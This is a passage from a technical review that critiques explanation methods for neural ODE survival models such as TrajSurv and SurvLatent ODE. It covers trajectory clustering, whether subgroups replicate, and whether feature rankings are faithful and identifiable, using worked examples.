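To find typical courses of illness, Zeng and colleagues grouped the latent trajectories with dynamic time warping, a way of measuring the distance between two sequences that may run at different speeds. It lines up the hourly states of two patients, and one state may match several in the other sequence. The algorithm fills in a table of running totals:

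R(a, b) = d(a, b) + the smallest of R(a−1, b−1), R(a−1, b) and R(a, b−1)

Here d(a, b) is the distance between state a of one patient and state b of the other, and the last running total in the table is the distance between the two trajectories. For example, if the latent state is a single number, one patient's states might be 8, 8, 5, 2 and another's 8, 5, 2, 2. Comparing them hour by hour gives a total difference of 6. Dynamic time warping matches both of the first patient's 8s to the second patient's single 8, the 5 to the 5, and the first patient's single 2 to both of the second patient's 2s. This gives a distance of zero, because the two patients followed the same course, the first an hour later than the second.

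The method produced four groups in the MIMIC-III test set.

| Group | Average SOFA score | Survival |
|---|---|---|
| Initially severe, quickly improving | Starts high and falls rapidly | Highest |
| Initially severe, staying severe | Stays high, with a slight early rise | Lowest |
| Initially mild, slowly improving | Starts lower and falls slowly | Intermediate |
| Initially mild, staying mild | Starts lower and remains stable | Intermediate |

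The survival curves differed significantly between the groups, which mainly confirms that the model predicts well. TrajSurv computes each patient's risk from the end of the trajectory, so any grouping of the trajectories will tend to separate high predicted risks from low ones, and if the predictions are good, survival will differ too. The difference is therefore weak evidence for Zeng and colleagues' interpretation that the trajectories capture meaningful patterns of illness. The SOFA curves have a similar weakness, since the training arranged the latent space by SOFA.

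The groups' names are also odd because they refer to speed, which dynamic time warping discounts by design. A patient whose states are 8, 8, 5, 5, 2, 2 is at distance zero from one whose states are 8, 5, 2, although the first took twice as long to improve. Speed can still influence the groups because the training also used the SOFA trend, but the boundary between quick and slow improvement might have been different with another distance measure.

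### Two patients

Zeng and colleagues then used the latent space to explain two individual predictions. They labelled regions of the space by averaging the organ scores of the 50 nearest latent states. In one corner, for example, severe cardiovascular problems dominated.

TrajSurv predicted that the first patient would do well. The patient's path lay in the severe but quickly improving group and passed through a region of severe but improving neurological symptoms, then one of mild symptoms. This agreed with the patient's actual SOFA scores and with the discharge note, which recorded neurological improvement after coronary bypass surgery on the first day.

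The model predicted a poor outcome for the second patient. The patient's path began among the mild, slowly improving group, then shifted abruptly to the group that stayed severe, passing through regions associated with the failure of several organs. There was no discharge note, but the SOFA scores and diagnosis codes were consistent with sepsis and a rapid decline, and the patient died within 300 hours.

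Both readings match the records, but two examples are too few to show how often such readings are wrong. The second case also shows that the group label is provisional. Before the sudden shift, a clinician would have seen the patient's path among those of patients who were mildly ill and slowly improving. That description may have been accurate at the time, but it gave no warning of the shift.

The first case has a more specific problem, which is that the model had no direct information on whether the patient was awake. SOFA grades the nervous system with the Glasgow Coma Scale, a bedside score of consciousness, but TrajSurv's 53 MIMIC-III inputs include no coma score. The model could learn from the SOFA scores used in training which blood results and vital signs tend to go with a low coma score, and the region's label came from the patient's neighbours in the latent space. The explanation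 therefore means only that patients with similar measurements often had neurological symptoms that improved. That was also true of this patient, but it might not be true of another, and a nurse can check consciousness directly in a minute.

Even the neighbours' scores may not reflect neurological illness. Patients usually arrive from heart surgery still sedated and wake up over the following hours. Xu and colleagues, who also calculated SOFA scores from MIMIC-III, used the lowest coma score in each six-hour period regardless of sedation. If Zeng and colleagues did the same, some of the "improving neurologic symptoms" probably reflected anaesthetic wearing off. TrajSurv's inputs include pulmonary artery pressure, which staff often monitor after heart surgery, so the model may have been able to distinguish these patients. This is an inference from the published methods, which do not describe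 how Zeng and colleagues handled sedation.

### Heart surgery and the best survivors

Surprisingly, patients who start out severely ill survive better than those who start out mildly ill, possibly because many of the severely ill had just had planned heart surgery. These patients need a ventilator and blood-pressure drugs for a few hours, which gives them high SOFA scores, but most then recover quickly. If so, their better survival would be due to the reason they were admitted, and a rapid fall in SOFA might mean much less in a patient with pneumonia.

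*Minimum heart rate and mortality after cardiac surgery* included 8,243 heart-surgery patients from MIMIC-III, a database of 53,423 intensive-care admissions. Such patients can have a very low risk of death. In *Association between delta anion gap and hospital mortality*, only 19 of 2,860 patients (0.7%) in the heart-surgery recovery unit died in hospital, although this was a selected sample. By comparison, 1,743 of 20,258 admissions (8.6%) in TrajSurv's MIMIC-III cohort ended in death.

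There is good evidence that heart surgery does not fully explain at least the general pattern. Xu and colleagues applied dynamic time warping directly to the SOFA scores of 4,678 MIMIC-III patients with sepsis over their first 72 hours. The rapidly improving group started with the highest average score, 5.5, but had the lowest hospital mortality, 5.5%. The rapidly worsening group started at 4.5, and 28.3% of its patients died. Only 4.5% to 6.7% of each group had entered through the heart-surgery unit, so differences in that share could not have produced the gap in mortality.

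Early improvement therefore seems to be a good sign in sepsis too. Zeng and colleagues do not report the reasons for admission in each group, so it is unknown how much heart surgery contributes to TrajSurv's best-surviving group. They could find out by comparing those reasons, or by removing the heart-surgery patients and clustering the rest again. Until someone does, a clinician has little basis for telling a pneumonia patient's family that the patient belongs to the group with the best survival.

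### Clot-risk groups in SurvLatent ODE

Moon and colleagues used SurvLatent ODE's latent states to cluster 2,630 cancer patients whom they had kept out of training. For each patient, they took the latent states just before the final layer of the part of the network that predicts blood clots, and summed them over the year after the prediction. They then sorted the patients into four clusters with k-means, an algorithm that divides points into a chosen number of groups around central points.

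The four groups differed significantly in how many patients later developed clots. To describe the groups, Moon and colleagues tested which features at the time of prediction were associated with group membership, after accounting for the Khorana score, the standard clinical score for clot risk in cancer. The highest-risk group was associated with pancreatic cancer and with platelet, haemoglobin and white-cell counts, all in the directions doctors would expect. It was also associated with neutrophils (a type of white cell), albumin and a liver enzyme, and earlier research gives some support for these associations.

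The model learned this latent space without a severity score, so the analysis avoids TrajSurv's problem of training and testing on the same score. But the states came from a layer that only predicts clots, so grouping patients by these states is close to grouping them by predicted clot risk. When Moon and colleagues grouped patients by death risk, they used the states from the death decoder. Summing over the year also discards the order of events, so a patient whose states change early can have the same total as one whose states change late. The clusters therefore describe levels of risk better than courses of illness.

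The associations show which patients ended up in the high-risk group, but they do not explain how the model reached its predictions. If pancreatic cancer is common in that group, the model may have used the diagnosis itself or blood results that often accompany it.

### Whether the groups would appear again

A clustering algorithm will return four groups when asked for four, even if the patients vary continuously, with no distinct groups. To show that the groups are more than a convenient division, researchers can repeat the clustering on random subsets of patients and check whether the same people stay together. They can also test whether four groups fit better than three or five, and look for the same groups in patients from another hospital.

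Zeng and colleagues report none of these tests for their four clusters. The data came from MIMIC-III, a single-centre database (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016, *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database*). Zeng and colleagues had also trained TrajSurv on eICU, which covers many American hospitals, so they could have looked for the clusters there. A full test would include retraining the model, since each training run may produce a somewhat different latent space.

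Other intensive-care research gives reasons for caution. The best-known sepsis groups come from SENECA, a 2019 American study that used 29 routine measurements to divide patients into four types. In *Multicenter Validation of Clinical Sepsis Phenotypes*, Yoon, Sjöholm and colleagues (2026) repeated its method as closely as they could on 48,246 patient encounters in Stockholm, Oxford and Oslo. They assigned each patient to the nearest SENECA type and, separately, to the nearest type found in the local data. They then measured the agreement between the two assignments with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.32 in Stockholm, 0.37 in Oslo and 0.40 in Oxford.

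The SENECA types still had very different death rates in the new hospitals, ranging from 5% to 33% in Stockholm. Yoon and colleagues note that clustering many measurements would be expected to produce such differences. Groups can differ greatly in mortality and still fail to replicate, which is directly relevant to TrajSurv because its survival curves are the main evidence that its groups matter.

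Looser tests give more favourable results. *Identification and Characterization of Sepsis Phenotypes in an Indian Cohort* found four clusters and paired each with a SENECA type. The distances within pairs ranged from 2.87 to 6.34, so some matches were much better than others. This kind of pairing always finds a partner for every cluster, and it does not test whether the same patient would receive the same label under both systems.

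Groups based on SOFA trajectories have done better. Xu and colleagues chose four groups using several statistical criteria, and a different clustering method assigned patients to much the same groups. They found similar average curves in three other sets of sepsis patients, one from 208 hospitals. This is the closest support for TrajSurv's groups, since it uses the same severity score and distance measure. It is still a weaker test than the one by Yoon and colleagues. The four curves roughly rose, fell, rose then fell, and fell then rose. These are the simplest shapes a changing score can take, so they might appear in almost any hospital.

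The number of groups also varies with the patients. *Identifying organ dysfunction trajectory-based subphenotypes in critically ill patients with COVID-19* used dynamic time warping on SOFA scores and found two groups, one worsening and one recovering, in both hospital cohorts. Within each level of initial severity, the two groups looked much alike at the start. A patient's group may therefore be hard to recognise when a doctor has to decide what to do, even if it is clear later.

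Clustering a learned latent space may make the groups more stable. *Representation Learning and Spectral Clustering* reports that clusters of sepsis patients were more consistent under resampling when based on a learned summary than on processed clinical measurements. This supports TrajSurv's general approach, but consistency within one learned space does not show that another hospital's data would produce the same groups.

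In acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure, repeated analyses of several trials have found the same two types of patient, one with much more inflammation than the other. According to *Phenotype clustering in health care*, a review for clinicians, the two may also respond differently to treatment. There is no comparable agreement on sepsis subtypes. *Uncovering heterogeneity in sepsis*, a page from the European Society of Intensive Care Medicine, puts their number at more than 100.

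Researchers could also give each patient a probability of belonging to each subgroup instead of assigning them to just one. Jia, Selby and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *A Novel Multi-view Mixture Model Framework for Longitudinal Clustering*, using neural ODEs to model how creatinine changes in patients with a rare disease of the blood vessels. The probabilities can show that the grouping is uncertain when a patient lies between two subgroups.

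Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue in *Exploring disease axes as an alternative to distinct clusters* that sepsis is better described by several continuous scales than by mutually exclusive types. The same patient can score high or low on each scale. This approach would suit TrajSurv well because its latent space is continuous. The screen could show the organ scores of the most similar patients, and how widely those scores vary, instead of naming one of four groups.

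## Whether the explanation describes what the model computes

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it describes what the model computes, and plausible to the degree that it fits what clinicians already believe. A feature list headed by urea looks sensible to a doctor, as does a latent trajectory that passes through a region of improving symptoms, but either could misdescribe the model.

Suppose a model predicts death mainly from the hour at which staff took blood. A faithful explanation would name the hour, and clinicians would find it absurd. An explanation that listed urea and lactate would satisfy them but hide the fault. The faithful explanation is more useful because it gives clinicians a reason to distrust the prediction.

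Most of the evidence that Zeng and colleagues give for the vector field concerns its plausibility. The field agrees with earlier intensive-care studies and known physiology, but that cannot show how TrajSurv works. Similar results across three random seeds cannot show this either, because an unfaithful method can give the same wrong answer each time.

Not all researchers define faithfulness the same way. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) defines it as closeness to the true relationships between features and outcome. By this definition, an explanation that accurately reports a false relationship the model has learned would be unfaithful, even though someone checking the model needs to know about that relationship.

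### From moving the state to moving the risk

The columns of TrajSurv's vector field are faithful in a narrow sense by construction, because the model uses them to move the latent state. But a clinician who reads a column's norm as the reason for a high risk can be misled, because G, the network that computes the log-risk, may respond strongly to movement in one direction and hardly at all to movement in another.

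The chain rule from calculus connects the state's movement to the risk. Let ∇G be the gradient of G, a list of numbers giving how fast the log-risk rises as each latent number rises. Then, as the state moves,

dG/dt = ∇G(z) · dz/dt = Σⱼ (∇G(z) · fⱼ(z)) dXⱼ/dt

Here fⱼ is the column for feature j, and the sum includes the time channel. The product ∇G · fⱼ is the rise in log-risk per unit rise in the feature.

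Take a two-number latent state with ∇G = (0.1, 1), so the risk depends mostly on the second number.

| Feature | Column | Column norm | Rise in log-risk per unit rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urea | (3, 0) | 3 | 0.3 |
| Lactate | (0, 1) | 1 | 1.0 |

The column norm ranks urea first because urea moves the state three times as far as lactate does. But lactate has more than three times the effect on log-risk. If these rates stayed constant, a one-unit rise in urea would multiply the hazard by 1.35, and a one-unit rise in lactate by 2.72.

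A variable's contribution also depends on how fast it is changing. If urea is rising by 0.2 units an hour and lactate by 0.05, urea adds 0.06 to the log-risk per hour and lactate adds 0.05, so urea again contributes more. Identifying what is driving one patient's risk therefore requires the column, the gradient and the velocity.

TrajSurv's training on SOFA scores is a reason to expect its norms to include movement that reflects SOFA without changing the risk. But SOFA also predicts death, so much of the movement that reflects SOFA probably changes the risk too. Zeng and colleagues could measure this overlap by computing ∇G · fⱼ, which standard neural-network software can do automatically, but they report only norms and cosines.

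Adding up the changes over the whole record gives

G(z(tₙ)) = G(z(0)) + Σⱼ ∫ (∇G(z) · fⱼ(z)) dXⱼ, with the integrals running from 0 to tₙ

Each integral is one feature's contribution to the log-risk, and the equation is exact apart from the solver's rounding. For a hypothetical patient, the screen might show that the first readings put the log-risk 0.4 above average, rising lactate added 0.7, falling urea subtracted 0.2 and the passage of time added 0.1. The total is 1.0, so the hazard is about 2.7 times that of a patient with average log-risk. This breakdown could be far more useful to a clinician than a list of column norms. SurvLatent ODE's risk cannot be broken down this way because its vector field has no columns for clinical features.

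*AdaptiveDeltaXAI* (2026) applies a related idea to monitoring data centres, using a method called SWING to attribute the change between consecutive predictions to the input features. Explaining changes also matters in medicine, because a patient whose risk has risen to 30% needs a different response from one whose risk has fallen to 30%.

### What an average can hide

Zeng and colleagues average the vector field before computing the norms, which can give a feature a score of zero even when it affects the model in every latent state. If the feature's column is (1, 0) in half of the latent states and (−1, 0) in the rest, its norm is 1 everywhere, but the average column is (0, 0) and the feature ranks last.

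The feature's effect on risk need not cancel in the same way. Suppose ∇G is (1, 0) in the first half of the states and (−1, 0) in the second. A one-unit rise in the feature then adds 1 to the log-risk in every state. The averaged vector field would show no effect, even though the feature raises every patient's predicted risk.

Reversals are likely for measurements that are dangerous at both extremes, such as potassium. A good model should respond in opposite ways to a rise from a very low level, which is a recovery, and a rise from a high level, which is a deterioration. The averaged ranking may therefore undervalue such features. This is consistent with TrajSurv's high rankings for urea, bilirubin and creatinine, which are dangerous mainly when they are high, though they may rank highly simply because they are important.

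Potassium's effect on risk also reverses, so averaging signed risk contributions would lose that effect too. Nguyen and Guilloux avoid this in their own method by taking the absolute size of each feature's Shapley value for each patient, dividing it by that patient's total, and only then averaging over patients. The same order of steps would work for risk contributions.

### What the exact sum leaves open

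The risk contributions always add up to the right total, but the split between features depends on the path the measurements took. Suppose the log-risk is urea multiplied by lactate, and both rise from 0 to 1, so the log-risk rises by 1.

| Order of events | Urea's contribution | Lactate's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Urea rises first, then lactate | 0 | 1 |
| Lactate rises first, then urea | 1 | 0 |
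| Both rise together | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the laboratory measured both values only at the start and the end, the data are not enough to tell which rose first. The apparent order then comes from the curve that the model draws between readings. TrajSurv has about four usable hours per patient, so much of the apparent order depends on that curve.

TrajSurv's smooth curve can also create contributions where the laboratory found no change. Between two equal urea readings, for example, the curve can rise by 0.9 mg/dL and fall back. Suppose each extra mg/dL adds 0.03 to the log-risk on the way up, but each mg/dL lost subtracts only 0.02 on the way down because the latent state has changed. Urea then receives a contribution of 0.9 × (0.03 − 0.02) = 0.009. This is tiny, but larger swings would produce larger contributions. The explanation is still faithful because the model did compute that rise and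 fall, and it would mislead a clinician only if they took it as a fact about the patient's urea.

The sum also leaves the starting term, G(z(0)), undivided, so the effects of all the first readings stay mixed together. Integrated gradients could separate them by comparing the patient's first readings x with those of a reference patient x⁰. With F(x) as the log-risk computed from the first readings alone, feature j receives

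(xⱼ − x⁰ⱼ) ∫ ∂F(x⁰ + α(x − x⁰))/∂xⱼ dα, with α running from 0 to 1

and the shares add up to F(x) − F(x⁰). They also depend on the reference patient. Langbein, Koenen and Wright (2025), in *Gradient-based Explanations for Deep Learning Survival Models*, point out that a reference of zero can be a poor choice because a laboratory value of zero may itself mean illness. Their method, GradSHAP(t), averages over many reference patients drawn from the data.

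Explanations by similar trajectories have a different problem because they describe the patient's whole path, while the risk depends only on the last latent state. Two patients who end in the same state get the same prediction, even if one declined steadily and the other collapsed suddenly. The course of the illness can affect the risk only through what the last state retains. "This patient is following the course of those who died" may therefore describe the path accurately without explaining the prediction.

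### Removing the evidence

The usual test of faithfulness is to remove the readings that an explanation ranks highest and see how much the prediction changes. *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* ran this test on three neural networks, each trained on MIMIC-IV to predict death, length of stay and a dangerous complication of diabetes. For about 1,000 randomly chosen samples, the study removed the features that each explanation method marked as relevant, which should change the prediction a lot, and then those it marked as irrelevant, which should change it little. The study combined the two results into a single score and compared it with the score for features picked at random.

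Integrated gradients and SHAP did better than random selection in all nine combinations of network and task. LIME and DeepLIFT, a faster relative of integrated gradients, each did worse than random selection in three of the nine. LIME is among the best-known explanation methods, but a clinician could not tell from its output when a random list would describe the model better. SHAP was slow, and explaining all 137,778 mortality samples with it would have taken an estimated 300 hours. The study did not include a neural ODE or neural CDE, so its ranking of methods may not apply to them.

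As with SHAP, the result depends on the values that replace the missing ones. For this reason, *GRAIL* (2026), which covers heart tracings among other data, scores every explanation twice, once with neutral replacements that may not resemble real data and once with realistic ones. In a neural CDE, replacing a patient's urea readings with the population average changes the starting state as well as the later velocities, so the test mixes the effect of urea's level with the effect of its changes. Keeping the first reading and holding the later ones at that value would be a fairer test of a claim about changes.

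*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) shows that three ways of measuring faithfulness can rank the same explanations differently. One problem is that effects can cancel. If an explanation correctly picks out one reading that raises the risk and another that lowers it, removing both may leave the prediction unchanged, and a simple test would score both readings as irrelevant. *TIMING* (2025) deals with this by removing points step by step and adding up the size of each change in the prediction.

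Some evaluations use a looser standard. *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications* judged the explanations from 14 methods by eye, partly by whether they stayed stable from one time step to the next. Clinicians have good reason to want stable explanations, but stability is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness, because a faithful explanation has to change abruptly when the model's computation does.

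### Scrambling the weights

Another test changes the model instead of the data. A researcher scrambles the network's learned parameters and generates the explanation again. If the explanation looks the same, it cannot be describing what the network learned.

Hancox, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable temporal graph-based CNNs for predicting hip replacement risk using EHR data*, added random noise to the weights of a network that predicts hip replacement from patients' records. They measured how much four kinds of display, some in several versions, changed across 10,486 patients. One kind shades each visit by its percentage influence on the prediction. The shading changed by an average of 0.03 points in the version based on the single internal pattern that best separated the two groups of patients, and by 2.25 and 1.65 points in the versions based on the mean and the median of all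 the patterns. A display of another kind changed by 15.89.

Hancox and colleagues also asked seven clinicians to judge the four kinds of display for five patients each. The kind that includes the 0.03 version got the most votes for easiest to interpret, 15 out of 35. The paper's example figure uses that version, so the clinicians may well have seen it. If they did, the display they chose most often barely depended on what the model had learned.

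For TrajSurv, we can work out part of this test without running the model. Scrambling the weights of G and leaving the rest of the model alone would make the predicted risks meaningless, but it wouldn't change any column norm or cosine, because none of them uses G. The column norm therefore fails by construction as an explanation of the predicted risk. Risk contributions would change, because they include ∇G. They also stay the same when the latent variables are rescaled and the networks adjusted to compensate, whereas the norms change.

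### Planting a known signal

With real patients, nobody knows the right explanation in advance, so researchers simulate patients whose risk follows a rule they chose. They then train a model on the simulated data and check whether the explanation recovers that rule.

*Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (2020) tested several kinds of network and explanation method on synthetic data recorded over time, and found that the explanations generally failed to identify which features mattered at which times. They improved substantially when the method first rated the importance of each time step and then of the features within it.

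Krzyziński, Baniecki and colleagues (2022) did better in *SurvSHAP(t)* with survival models that use fixed features. Their method calculates a Shapley value for each feature at every point on the predicted survival curve. They simulated 1,000 patients with five features. The first lowered the hazard early on and raised it later, the next three had constant effects, and the fifth was noise. They then trained a Cox model and a random survival forest, which averages many decision trees. They counted the patients for whom a feature's contribution was positive during one part of the follow-up and negative during another, with each part lasting more than 5% of the follow-up.

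| Feature | Random survival forest | Cox model |
|---|---|---|
| First (effect reverses) | 95.4% | 0% |
| Second (constant effect) | 12.7% | 0% |
| Third (constant effect) | 15.4% | 7.2% |
| Fourth (constant effect) | 27.4% | 6.6% |
| Fifth (noise) | 48.1% | 1.5% |

The zero for the first feature in the Cox model is correct. The feature's effect reverses in the data, but this Cox model cannot represent a reversal, so a faithful explanation should not show one. The 48.1% for the noise feature is more concerning. Its contributions fluctuated slightly around zero, so a reader who looked only at their direction would see a reversal that was not built into the data.

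In a second experiment, Krzyziński and colleagues used Cox models, whose coefficients give the correct order of importance for each patient. Their method's rankings had an average rank correlation with that order of 0.917 and 0.745 on two simulated data sets, where 1 is perfect agreement. SurvLIME, a version of LIME for survival models, scored 0.763 and 0.454. This is good evidence of faithfulness because the correct order comes from the model itself.

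Langbein and colleagues ran similar tests on neural survival models, with 10,000 simulated patients. One feature was harmful until time 2 and protective afterwards. The gradients showed this reversal in two of the three networks. The third, DeepSurv, could not learn the reversal because it keeps the ratio between patients' hazards constant over time. TrajSurv's risk formula follows DeepSurv's, so a faithful explanation of TrajSurv could never show that a reading is dangerous in the first week after the prediction and harmless in the second.

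GradSHAP(t) also ranked features almost exactly as SurvSHAP(t) did, in line with the planted effects. It ran much faster, which is useful when a model has 53 features and a hospital might want to update the explanation after every blood test.

Planted signals test the model and the explanation together. If an explanation misses the signal, the explanation may be wrong or the model may never have learned the signal, and Nguyen and Guilloux acknowledge that they cannot tell which when a model predicts poorly. Of these tests, their simulation comes nearest to testing a neural CDE, and in it CoxSig's explanations were the closest to the theoretical pattern. This supports using Shapley values on models driven by changes in the measurements, but it does not test explanations read from a vector field. The theoretical pattern is also only a rough guide because it measures something slightly different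 from a Shapley value.

Zeng and colleagues report no removal, weight-scrambling or planted-signal test of TrajSurv's explanations. A useful simulation would include one measurement that affects the severity score but not death, and another that affects death but not the score. If the trained model gave the first measurement the longer column, the simulation would show that how much a measurement moves the state can differ in practice from how much it moves the risk.

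### Feeding the model a chosen history

Instead of using gradients, a researcher can run the model with two different histories for one measurement and compare the outputs. The difference is faithful by definition because it is what the model computes for those inputs.

*Neural ODE enhanced linear mixed effect models for estimating complex association patterns* applies this approach to cognitive test scores. The method averages everyone's predicted scores under each of two body mass index (BMI) histories, then calculates the difference between the two averages, with a confidence interval.

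The study tested the method on two sets of 100 simulated cohorts. In one set, each person's score depended on their accumulated BMI. The true difference in score between a constant BMI of 28 and one of 23 grew from 0.5 points after two years to 2.5 after ten. The average estimates were within about 5% of the true value, and the 95% confidence intervals contained it in 92% to 98% of the cohorts.

The study also compared two BMI histories, one that stayed low and rose late and one that stayed high and fell late. The neural ODE model correctly predicted a worse score for the second history, because the person had spent more years at a high BMI. A model that treated high current BMI as harmful would predict a better score for the second history at the end, when its BMI is lower.

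In the other set of cohorts, only current BMI mattered, and the results were nearly as good. However, the best-fitting version of the model sent BMI straight to the output and left it out of the differential equation. The results therefore support the comparison of outputs but do not show what the differential equation had learned.

The same approach would work for TrajSurv. A program could hold a patient's urea at its first value, leave the other readings unchanged and run the model again. If the log-risk fell from 1.2 to 0.9, the model's predicted hazard would be 26% lower without the rise in urea. That is the model's response to an altered record, but treating the patient's urea might have a different effect.

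This answer can differ from the risk contribution even when both are exact. In the example where the log-risk is urea multiplied by lactate and both rise together, each has a risk contribution of 0.5, but holding either one at zero removes the whole rise of 1. The risk contributions divide up the rise that occurred, while the second run, with urea held at zero, gives the prediction for a patient whose urea never rose. A screen that showed either number would need to label it.

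The chosen history also has to be realistic. A record in which creatinine triples while urea stays flat may resemble nothing in the training data, so the model's output for it may reveal little about how the model handles real patients' records. Using urea readings from a real patient with a similar creatinine course would reduce this problem.

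## Whether another explanation would fit equally well

A faithful explanation describes one trained model correctly, but another model might fit the same patients equally well and give a different explanation. A quantity is identifiable if the data and the model's design fix it uniquely. For example, if we know only that two numbers multiply to 12, their product is identifiable but the numbers themselves are not, since they could be 3 and 4 or 2 and 6. If TrajSurv's feature ranking is also not identifiable, a clinician who checks the kidneys first because urea tops the list is relying on a ranking that another training run could have changed.

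### Redrawing the latent axes

The numbers in TrajSurv's latent state have no units, and no laboratory can measure them. Take an invertible matrix A and describe every state by w = Az instead of z. The model's three networks can compensate for the change:

g̃(X(0)) = A g(X(0))

f̃(w) = A f(A⁻¹w)

G̃(w) = G(A⁻¹w)

The new state then moves by dw/dt = A f(z) · dX/dt = f̃(w) · dX/dt, so it follows the old path in new coordinates. At the end, G̃(w) equals G(z), so every patient's log-risk is unchanged. But the column for feature j changes from fⱼ to A fⱼ. Its norm and its cosines with the other columns generally change too, unless A is a rotation or reflection. Scaling all directions equally is also harmless, because it preserves the cosines and the ranking of the norms.

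Suppose the urea column is (1, 1), the creatinine column is (1, −1), and the gradient of the log-risk is (0.5, 0.2).

| Axes | Urea column | Creatinine column | Cosine | Rise in log-risk per unit of urea | Rise in log-risk per unit of creatinine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| First axis stretched threefold | (3, 1) | (3, −1) | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Second axis stretched threefold | (1, 3) | (1, −3) | −0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

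All three versions make identical predictions, but urea and creatinine look unrelated in one, similar in another and opposed in the third. The risk contributions stay the same because the gradient changes inversely to the columns. If an axis becomes three times as long, the log-risk rises a third as fast along it. In symbols, the new gradient is (A⁻¹)ᵀ∇G, and its dot product with A fⱼ is still ∇G · fⱼ.

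The ranking of variables by norm can change as well. If urea's column is (3, 0) and lactate's is (0, 1), urea ranks first. Stretching the second axis fourfold raises lactate's norm to 4, above urea's 3, without changing any patient's predicted risk.

The MIMIC-III model has 54 columns, including the one for time. With 64 latent numbers, all 54 average columns can be linearly independent, meaning none is a weighted sum of the others. If they are, A can be chosen to turn them into any other 54 independent columns, and so to produce any ranking of the features. With 32 latent numbers, the columns cannot all be independent, which limits what A can produce. Curved changes of axes are also possible, and they can alter a column differently in different parts of the latent space.

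Some facts hold under every change of axes. A column of zeros stays zero, so "this feature never moves the state" is a meaningful claim. Two parallel columns at the same state also stay parallel. But a cosine of 0.60, like the one for urea and creatinine in TrajSurv, is meaningful only relative to the chosen axes.

Explanations based on similar trajectories depend on the axes too, because they rely on distances. Suppose patient P's state is (0, 0), Q's is (1, 0) and R's is (0, 2), so P is closer to Q. Stretching the first axis threefold moves Q to (3, 0), which makes P closer to R. The same stretch could change which 50 neighbours are used to describe a region of the latent space, or which of the four groups a patient is assigned to.

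Ordinary networks can make the adjustments exactly if f and g end in a linear layer. Some neural CDEs end f with a tanh function, which keeps every entry of its output between −1 and 1. Such a network may only be able to approximate the stretched version, so the tanh narrows the choice somewhat.

### Why training prefers some axes

A defender of TrajSurv can reply that training constrains the choice of axes. The contrastive loss compares latent states by their similarity. Zeng and colleagues do not define the similarity measure, but with either of the usual choices, distance or the cosine between states, stretching one axis would generally change the loss and a rotation would not. Rotations do not change column norms or cosines, so the loss removes most of the freedom to change the axes in ways that would alter them.

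This is a good reply, but it changes what the explanation means. Training with this loss encourages axes on which distance reflects differences in SOFA score and trend. A long urea column therefore partly shows that urea moves patients far along axes shaped by SOFA. The axes also depend on settings such as the weight of the contrastive loss and the weight of the trend within it. Zeng and colleagues chose the settings that gave the best C-index on validation patients, but other settings might predict almost as well with different axes.

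Weight decay and random initialisation also favour some axes over others during training. Weight decay, which is part of the AdamW training algorithm, shrinks the network's weights slightly at every step. Stretching an axis makes some weights larger and others smaller, so weight decay favours a balance between them. Random initialisation usually starts all the latent numbers on a similar scale, which makes very uneven axes less likely. Both make the explanation more repeatable, but for reasons unrelated to illness.

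The stability across three random seeds is consistent with this. If each run had settled on arbitrary axes, the cosine between urea and creatinine would have varied widely, but it stayed at 0.60 ± 0.06. If the 0.06 is a standard deviation, a 95% confidence interval for the average cosine runs from about 0.45 to 0.75. The interval is wide because there were only three runs, but it is clearly above zero. A hospital that retrained TrajSurv in the same way on similar patients would probably see urea near the top again.

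Stability across seeds does not show that an equally accurate model built differently would give the same explanation. The seeds changed the random split of the data, but the architecture and training objective stayed the same. Each training set held 70% of the patients, so any two shared about 70% of their members. Zeng and colleagues also trained a version without the contrastive loss. This version ranked patients only slightly less well. Comparing its column norms with those of the full model would be a more informative test, because it would show how much of the column-norm ranking comes from SOFA, but they do not report this comparison.

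Researchers could also measure columns in a way that linear changes of axes do not affect. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the latent states across patients, which records how widely patients differ in each direction. The length

√(fⱼᵀ Σ⁻¹ fⱼ)

compares how far a feature moves the state with how much patients vary in that direction. Stretching an axis stretches both equally, so the length stays the same, although it still leaves out the effect on risk.

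### Measurements that move together

Risk contributions have a separate identifiability problem when features rise and fall together. TrajSurv's inputs include haemoglobin, haematocrit and red blood cell count, which are closely related measures of the same cells. If haemoglobin and haematocrit always changed by the same amount on the standardised scale, the motion of the latent state would depend only on the sum of their two columns.

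| Version | Haemoglobin column | Haematocrit column | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | (0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Uneven split | (−0.5, 0) | (1.5, 0) | (1, 0) |

With a gradient of (1, 0), a rise in haemoglobin adds to the risk in the even version and subtracts from it in the uneven one. The two versions give every patient the same prediction if they also start from the same state. Both use the same axes, so measuring the columns differently would not help.

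Real measurements are not perfectly correlated, so the data contain some information about how to split the risk among the three measures, but perhaps not much. Haematocrit is among the five features that the TrajSurv paper highlights, and its position may partly reflect how training made that split. Other such groups in the inputs include bicarbonate with calculated total carbon dioxide, and prothrombin time with the international normalised ratio, which laboratories calculate from it. Adding up the risk contributions within each group would give a more stable explanation and would suit doctors, who already think of these results together.

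### Fields that depend on the solver

A numerical solver follows the vector field in finite steps, and training adjusts the field until those steps give good predictions. Suppose a latent variable z should fall from 1 to 0.5 in an hour under the equation dz/dt = −az. The simplest solver, Euler's method, calculates each change in z by multiplying its current speed by the length of the step. The right value of a is 0.5 if the solver takes a single one-hour step, and about 0.69 if it takes many tiny steps. Both give the same prediction at one hour, but speeds in the second field are 39% higher.

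In *When are Neural ODE Solutions Proper ODEs?*, Ott, Katiyar and colleagues (2020) found this effect in trained networks. They trained neural ODEs with various step lengths on two artificial classification tasks and two standard image datasets, then tested each model with other solvers. When the solver stayed the same, accuracy did not clearly depend on step length, so the problem did not show up in accuracy. But models trained with long steps lost accuracy sharply when tested with a more precise solver. In one task, the paths of a model trained with eight steps also crossed, which exact solutions of such an equation cannot do. Below a critical step length, which differed between tasks, switching to a more precise solver made no clear difference.

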